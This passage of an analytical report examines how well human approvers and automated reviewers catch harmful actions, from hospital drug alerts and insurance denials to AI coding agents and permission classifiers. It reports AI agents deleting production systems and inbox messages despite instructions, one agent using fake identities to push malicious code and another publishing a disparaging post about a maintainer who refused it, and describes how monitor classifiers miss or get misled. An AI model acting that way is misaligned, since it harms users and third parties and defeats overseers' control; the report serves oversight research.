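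One remedy is to make alerts harder to dismiss. Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of a "nearly hard stop" alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. After 57.2% of these alerts, the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it, though none came to harm. The trial counted cancelled orders as successes, so some of its successes may have been cancellations of drugs that patients needed.

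Another hospital required doctors to get a password, which changed every day, from a pharmacist before they could override a drug interaction alert. The pharmacist first explained the danger. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. They can't have done so by reflex, but they may still have misjudged the risk.

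Hospitals can also show doctors fewer alerts. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises a trial with 9,887 intensive-care patients in which the software warned only of highly relevant interactions. High-risk drug combinations became 12% to 14% less common, and doctors appropriately monitored more of those they did prescribe. This result is not directly comparable with the hard stop's apparently larger gain, because the hard-stop trial counted responses to a single alert, while this one counted the drugs patients received.

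The trial is encouraging for agent prompts too, though it depended on knowing which interactions were dangerous in intensive care. In the simulated day of errands, an AI filter that sent people fewer, riskier requests did not lead them to block overreach more often. Unlike the doctors, who were experts who had been seeing too many alerts, those participants had no training in judging the requests.

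### Insurance denials signed in batches

Many American states require a health insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software called PxDx picked out claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took about ten seconds.

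Internal documents showed that doctors made more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of almost 80 doctors over the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if the director had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim.

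Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said these reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The company declined to answer more detailed questions. Former employees supported the account of rapid denials.

If that account is right, the doctors had a licence, a formal appointment and written criteria, but no time and no patient file in front of them. They could in principle refuse to sign, but they had no basis for refusing. Their position was much like that of an incidental approver, or worse, because a developer at a permission prompt at least sees the command.

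Cigna's feedback to its medical directors rewarded speed. A monthly scorecard showed how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% to do so, and a doctor who signed a wrongful denial would not see it again unless the patient appealed. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, lost his first appeal to another Cigna doctor. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. His case shows that two Cigna doctors could approve the same wrongful denial, but the reporting does not establish how many other denials were wrong.

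More careful review would have removed much of the system's financial benefit. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, checking each claim would have cost more than refusing it saved. The employer in the earlier inspection example wanted checks that its employees had reason to skip, but Cigna also gained from skipping them, because patients paid for the mistakes.

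Patients sued after the report appeared. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the central question is whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires, or only a human can. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with Maryland law.

Cigna moved to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that the plaintiffs misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). A plaintiff in another suit withdrew. Cigna later won part of the dispute (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*), but on 31 March 2025 a federal court in California allowed a class action to proceed (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use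 in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). That ruling did not decide whether the doctors' review was adequate.

### Breast screening that allots reading by risk

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which doubles the reading work. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That gain is about 9% of the roughly 5 cancers per 1,000 women that Swedish double reading finds.

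The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to use the second reader more selectively. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a workflow in which Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI workflow, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the about 7% that scored 10.

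Radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, but the software hid its marks on suspicious areas until they switched them on at the end of the reading. Their instructions were to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk images and slower to raise a false alarm in low-risk ones. In signal detection terms, they were trying to shift each radiologist's criterion to match how common cancer was in each risk group.

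*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

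| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the new workflow found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms barely changed. The ratio of interval cancers between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the difference could be due to chance. The upper bound is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling the new workflow no worse.

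The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't exclude it.

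The radiologists used their own judgement as well as the AI's scores. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite their instructions. If the programme had recalled everyone with a score of 10, it would have called back about 3,800 women instead of 1,110. In the laboratory experiment, by contrast, even the most experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. The MASAI readers knew that most women with a high score would turn out to be healthy, and they examined each image before they saw the AI's marks.

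They also had all the main features of a designed workflow. Their job was to read the images, they could see the original image, they had rules for each risk group, and they could overrule the AI. Clinical tests then showed whether a woman they had recalled had cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that detection was about 20% higher with AI in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. In the full trial, it was 29% higher. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from this feedback to use the AI better, though chance could also explain the rise.

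MASAI compared two complete workflows, so it can't show which feature mattered most. It had no group in which the AI read the images alone, so it also can't show how many cancers the radiologists found that the AI would have missed.

Norwegian data help explain why assigning readers by risk can work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening. If the share was similar in Sweden, screening found cancer in about 1 in 13 of the women whose images two radiologists read, and in about 1 in 1,100 of the rest. A second reader is much more useful in the first group. But the single reader of the other images had to look for very rare targets, which people are especially likely to miss. The software gave its top score to only 45% of interval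 cancers, so a workflow like MASAI's would leave more than half of them to one reader.

Other screening studies have hidden the AI's results from the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination first. A high AI score could then send the images to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement performed better than ordinary double reading, and it prevents the AI from swaying the initial judgements.

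The choice between the two designs remains open. Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies, which added AI to human reading in other ways, found only 4% to 5% more cancers, but differences in software may account for part of the gap. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If they keep the reading rules but stop tracking interval cancers, they will lose the best way to notice when readers or software start to miss more cancers.

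### Child-welfare workers and wrong risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on county records. The tool labels calls "mandatory" investigations if they have the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one of these calls without an investigation.

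The county later found that a technical fault had been feeding wrong values into the tool, often zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done up to December 2017. Nobody had asked the workers to look for faults in the tool, and they did not know they were part of a test.

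Workers investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but 57% of those given it by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correct and mistaken ones was somewhat larger than nine percentage points. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, but this doesn't measure how often they caught an error, because a call can deserve an investigation for reasons that the score leaves out.

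Workers did better when the tool showed too little risk than when it showed too much. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been sound, since after an investigation the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families, compared with 15% of the rest. At scores below the highest, though, workers showed no such clear tendency to discount scores that were too high.

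De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the workers' access to information independent of the tool. The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. They also had time to check the records, and had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. Because the study was retrospective, it can't separate these influences. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, so there were fewer large errors to study.

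The workers may have been relying on the call and the records rather than detecting mistakes in the score. That would still protect children from a faulty score, but it would not explain why investigations became more common after the county introduced the tool. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, yet workers investigated these calls about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was far too low. The tool may have made them pay more attention to family history in general, or something else may have changed at the same time.

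Workers caught individual errors without discovering the fault behind them. The tool showed them a score but not the values that went into it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the problem if they had seen those values, but might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. They also question whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since those workers would never have had to judge a call without a score.

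## Incidents in which a human approval step was in place

Allegheny County kept enough data for researchers to work out what its workers had seen when they overrode a wrong score. Companies rarely publish as much detail about accidents with AI agents. They may explain who could have refused an action and how that person came to have that role, but they often leave out what the person saw.

### An engineer with more access than expected

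In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use to track their spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. It also reports that AWS never published its internal report on the cause. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, Kiro had torn down and replaced part of a live system.

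The engineers using Kiro were in a position to refuse its actions because of their access. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that, according to employees, Amazon gives its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee quoted in The Stack said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

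Amazon replied in a post called *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. According to Techzine, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

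Amazon did not say in its post whether Kiro requested approval before it deleted anything. If it did, an engineer who believed their role had no access to the live system might reasonably have approved the deletion. If someone had turned off approval requests, nobody made a decision about this particular action. A clearer approval prompt could have helped only in the first case.

The two accounts of the cause are compatible, since an agent may have chosen a destructive repair and a misconfigured role may have let it go through. Amazon is right that the role would have let a person do the same damage, but an engineer fixing the fault by hand might never have chosen to delete the environment. The same excess access can therefore be more dangerous when an agent uses it. The accounts do conflict on whether there was a second outage. The Financial Times reported at least two outages, and Amazon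 called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access also may not see the commands an agent later runs with it. A correctly limited role would have blocked the deletion whether or not anyone was paying attention.

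### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that locked shoppers out of checkout. Amazon said that none of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

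This engineer was an incidental approver because a person still had to carry out the advice. The engineer could have refused by not following it. Amazon does not say whether the tool showed where the advice came from. A link to an old page might have raised doubts, but without one the engineer would have needed to know already that the advice was wrong.

Amazon also wrote that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. That explains the extent of the damage, but not why the engineer made the error.

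Accounts differ on whether Amazon then changed its sign-off rules for AI-assisted work. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes the Financial Times' account of a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they do not need this sign-off, and wrote in its post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

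*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes other evidence that the company was worried about AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

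Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The requirement is consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. Such a general rule would also cover changes that an engineer makes by hand after reading an AI tool's advice, which the engineer may not think of as AI-assisted.

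### What Anthropic's staff refused or found later

Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour includes cases in which an agent deleted branches on a shared server, attempted migrations of a production database, or uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The employee running each session was probably the person who could have refused the action, because they had started the session. Anthropic does not describe what these employees saw or say whether they had already allowed similar commands.

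The branches were deleted, but the migrations were only attempted. An employee may have refused the migrations, which would count as a human catch, or they may have failed for a reason that wouldn't, such as the database rejecting them.

Other examples that Anthropic adapted from the log suggest how little an approval prompt might have revealed. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else. If the prompt showed only a job number, the user would have had to recognise that it was the wrong one. In another case, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. A user could easily overlook that option in a familiar command.

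Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases of overreach from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore includes both actions that were caught and actions that were missed, which is unusual for a record of incidents. Anthropic does not say how many there were of each.

Even that split would not give the staff's catch rate, because it omits bad actions that an employee approved and nobody flagged. Suppose employees denied 26 of the actions and someone flagged the other 26 later. The catch rate would appear to be 50%, but if another 208 bad actions had gone unnoticed, the true rate would be 10%.

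The classifier's mistakes show that people can disagree about what a user has approved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push, which can overwrite shared history. In another, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A statement that "the user approved it" may therefore refer to a different action from the one that did the damage.

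### A confirmation that nothing enforced

A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yan briefly describes the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* as an example of an instruction that is not an enforced boundary.

The researcher had asked for this check herself and was the person meant to respond to it. She presumably also knew more than most users about how agents can fail. But the check was only a written instruction, and the agent could delete messages without following it. The agent went ahead without her confirmation, so the incident is poor evidence of how well people judge approval requests. Yan's account is second-hand and does not explain what the researcher could see before the deletions began.

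In Manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's answer before running a command. Yan built something similar for agents that use outside services. A separate program receives each of the agent's requests and follows the user's rules to pass it on, block it or ask the user. It also asks the user if no rule applies or if it can't determine what a tool does.

This arrangement still depends on identifying deletions correctly. An AI model classifies the tools from their descriptions, and its labels for the main type of action matched human labels for 90 of 100 tools it had not seen before. If it confidently labels a destructive tool as harmless, the user may never get a prompt. Users who do get a prompt still have to judge the action, and participants in Yan's experiment approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

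### A malicious change that people refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval.

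The project was myNetwork, a network scanning program. Its creator controlled the code and so could accept or refuse the change. The creator had not agreed to take part in AISI's test and did not know they were checking an agent's work. Nobody at AISI was approving the agent's actions one by one. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began.

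Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed that the proposed change was malicious. Reuters (2026) reports that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his CV. He had no authority to refuse the change, but the pull request was public, so he posted a warning on the project's page. Two accounts, both controlled by the agent, insisted that he was wrong and gave detailed explanations. Demir thought he was arguing with a person and began to doubt himself.

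According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then checked his conclusion by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The tests confirmed his suspicion, and the project's creator closed the pull request for security reasons.

Several conditions made this easier than judging a permission prompt. Demir could test the code directly, so he did not have to rely on the agent's account. The change also could not take effect until the creator accepted it, which gave him time to investigate. A permission prompt also delays an action, but the user may not be able to continue working until they answer.

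It is unclear how much the creator noticed independently. AISI writes that a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve" the code, and separately mentions a member of the public who opened it in an isolated environment. Reuters, which could not reach the creator for comment, describes the creator as eventually agreeing with Demir. The creator may already have had doubts, or might have accepted the change if Demir had not objected.

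AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Demir's case supports this, because he caught the deceptive change although he was not responsible for the project and might easily have been looking at a different one. His case does not show how often outsiders catch such changes.

AISI also cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It is tightening limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. These measures should leave fewer problems for people outside the institute to catch.

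Refusing an agent can also harm the person who refuses. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission because the project was not accepting submissions from AI. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that the agent then allegedly published a disparaging blog post about him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent had searched for his personal information and used what it found in its argument.

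Shambaugh was applying a standing rule and did not need to find a fault in the code, so his refusal doesn't show that he caught a bad change. Such a rule saves maintainers time and gives them a clear reason to refuse, though it also excludes useful work. Maintainers who expect a public attack may still be tempted to give in.

### What case reports leave out

People seldom publish accounts of harmful actions they stopped with one click. Suppose reviewers stop 90 of 100 bad actions, and the public learns of five of the ten that got through but only one of the 90 that were stopped. Failures would then outnumber successes five to one in the public record, even though the reviewers caught 90% of the bad actions. The myNetwork case became public partly because AISI was investigating its own test. If the agent had belonged to an ordinary criminal, the closed pull request might have attracted no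 attention.

A failure report that says "user error" or "the user approved it" can also obscure a poor prompt. The reports of damaged files showed that some prompts do not give users enough information to judge an action. An investigator needs the exact wording of the request and whatever else was on the screen to tell a careless approval from a reasonable mistake, and could easily blame the wrong person without them.

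Organizations also decide how much to disclose. Amazon responded publicly to the Kiro report but did not release its internal analysis. Anthropic chose which log entries to describe in an article introducing a product designed to block such actions. AISI disclosed its incident a week after discovering it, but left out the project's name and Demir's identity, which Reuters later reported. The unnamed employees who spoke to the Financial Times may also have had reasons to stress some facts over others.

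Collections of incidents can introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor includes AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) wrongly states that a British government lab developed the AI, when the lab was testing Anthropic's model. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages at the online shop and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused the shop's outages and that those outages involved AWS. A researcher who counted this entry as a failed human review would treat a disputed claim as fact.

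METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. AISI intends to have METR review AISI's own incident. To learn about human approval from such investigations, researchers would also need records of harmful actions that people refused, with what each person saw and how long they took to decide.

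## How products, employers and laws assign the checking

Software makers decide which of an agent's actions require approval, and employers can decide who gives it. For some uses of AI, the law also sets conditions the approver must meet.

### A choice between prompts and an automatic reviewer

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, which mostly aimed to ask little of the user, to state permissions precisely enough for a program to check, or to enforce them with ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same request. Twelve pursued the first aim, eleven the second and twelve the third, but none fully achieved all three.

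Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others learn from what people allow or deny at a prompt but don't let them undo what the system has learned. If people approve actions out of fatigue, such a system will learn to allow those actions. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues recommend against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and they could not approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all.

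Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but in one test it created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. An unsent draft does little harm, but an employer could not have relied on this setting to make sure that a person saw every action. Such tests can reveal that a prompt failed to appear, but not how often this happens, and companies change these products quickly.

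### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode puts an AI classifier in the user's place for most risky actions. According to Anthropic, an action can pass through four steps:

1. The program lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. It ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
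2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

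The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and malicious text in a file can't reach it directly. But the classifier also can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one the agent made up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and returns control to the human. If there is no user interface, the program ends the session instead.

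Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreach missed (52 tested) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 5 of 1,000 actions are overreach. The first stage alone would stop 4.7 of them on average but block 85 harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier stops about 4.2 and blocks only 4 harmless actions. For every 2,000 actions, Anthropic therefore accepts about one more missed overreach to avoid about 160 false refusals. This is reasonable for everyday coding, but a team working on a payment system might prefer the stricter first stage.

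The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

At a false refusal rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average before 20 were blocked. A session that reaches the limit has therefore probably gone wrong, unless the agent keeps retrying a harmless action that the classifier misjudges. The person who then takes over has much more reason to check than someone answering routine prompts. But they may not have been following the session, and would then have to work out what the agent has been doing before judging its next step. Anthropic has not reported how well people handle prompts at this point.

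Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, after its experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

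Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it used the results to improve the classifier. The 7% figure includes some attacks Anthropic had already seen, but the improved classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had not seen.

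In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Its advice to review high-stakes production changes personally works only if users recognise such a change before it happens. PocketOS did not know that its token gave access to production, so it would not have known to switch modes.

### How Codex and Copilot differ

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in the usual setup the agent can edit files and run commands in the current workspace without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. In the database example, a developer would get a prompt if the database were on another machine, but not if it were a file in the workspace. That roughly matches the stakes, since live customer records are seldom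 in a developer's project folder.

By default, the user answers these requests, but users can turn on Auto-review, which has a second agent answer them and leaves the sandbox unchanged. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, which would each have prompted the user under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the first agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

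In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of sampled real requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats the approval rate as a measure of usability. It would be a poor measure of safety, because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it. The reviewer's 90.3% can't be compared with the 83% of overreach that Anthropic's classifier stopped in March, because Anthropic used real cases.

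The blog post *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI withdrew a stricter policy requiring user approval before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Teams that still want a person to see such commands now have to write rules for specific ones, such as those that publish code to a shared server.

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes similar choices for GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor:

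| | Default | AI reviewer | What still reaches the person with the AI reviewer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans | Part of the default | Questions from the agent, and all prompts after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
| Codex | Ask before leaving the workspace or using the network | Optional | Cases where the agent finds no safer route after a denial |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask about any action that the settings don't already approve | Optional | Every action that the AI reviewer doesn't approve |

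Copilot's arrangement gives people the most chances to correct the AI reviewer's false refusals, but also the most chances to approve actions it was right to stop. In the simulated day of errands, people whose prompts an AI had filtered did not catch a larger share of overreach than people who saw every prompt.

Settings can also mislead users about what they will see. In VS Code, marking a terminal command "false" makes the editor ask before running it but does not block it. In some sessions, read-only or sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if the user has marked them "false". Microsoft describes these rules as a convenience and advises people who face serious risks to use a sandbox or container.

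Unlike human or AI reviewers, a sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but somebody must draw its boundary correctly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the boundary when too many routine actions need review, which also leaves fewer prompts for people to get used to.

### What employers have arranged

Employers can prevent staff from skipping permission prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that does this for Copilot. The setting guarantees that the prompts appear, but employees may still approve them without reading them.

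According to GitHub, administrators can choose which files Copilot's approval of a pull request may cover. If someone adds to the change after Copilot has approved it, GitHub cancels the approval. A company could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but keep human review for files where mistakes would be hardest to undo, such as payment code. It would still have to choose reviewers who know those files.

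OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. Auto-review handles routine requests.

At other companies, individual engineers seem to decide for themselves when to check. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed staff at three of Anthropic's customers:

- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks the comments that Claude writes on colleagues' pull requests before they go out.
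- At Gusto, a business software company, Chad Kunsman leaves auto mode for production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand.
- At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

These are sensible places to keep a human check, because a sent message or a deleted server is hard to undo. But the checks are mostly personal habits, and a colleague may have different ones. Anthropic also chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most.

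Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright, and Gusto limits what its agents can reach. Neither safeguard depends on anyone's attention. Amazon requires peer review for production access, which is more formal than the three engineers' habits but still relies on a person's attention.

None of these companies has published the share of bad actions that its human approvers stop. Gusto found that auto mode had denied something in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false refusal rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial, so the figure could arise even if every denial were a mistake. The breast-screening trial did far more to measure quality, since its researchers tracked the cancers that readers had missed.

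### Auditing whether people understand

Employers could also test whether the people who approve AI-written work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for leading AI companies, where models now write most of the code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. Those people must explain how they designed the work, how the code behaves and how they reached their conclusions. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully understands that.

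The team passes if at least one member can explain each important aspect. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, the company may suspend a whole unit's authority to release software. Individuals face no disciplinary action, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share *q* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

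1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding one. With a rate of 5%, 45 audits are necessary.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' training and access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. A large AI company could easily run such audits on its most important work, but no company could run them on every pull request, let alone every permission prompt.

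Nobody has yet tried these audits. Even if all 22 pilot audits ended in a pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that this result also wouldn't show whether staff understood their work well or the auditors asked poor questions.

They also expect audits to encourage staff to understand more, but the correlation they cite from Mosier and colleagues' work on accountability only weakly supports this.

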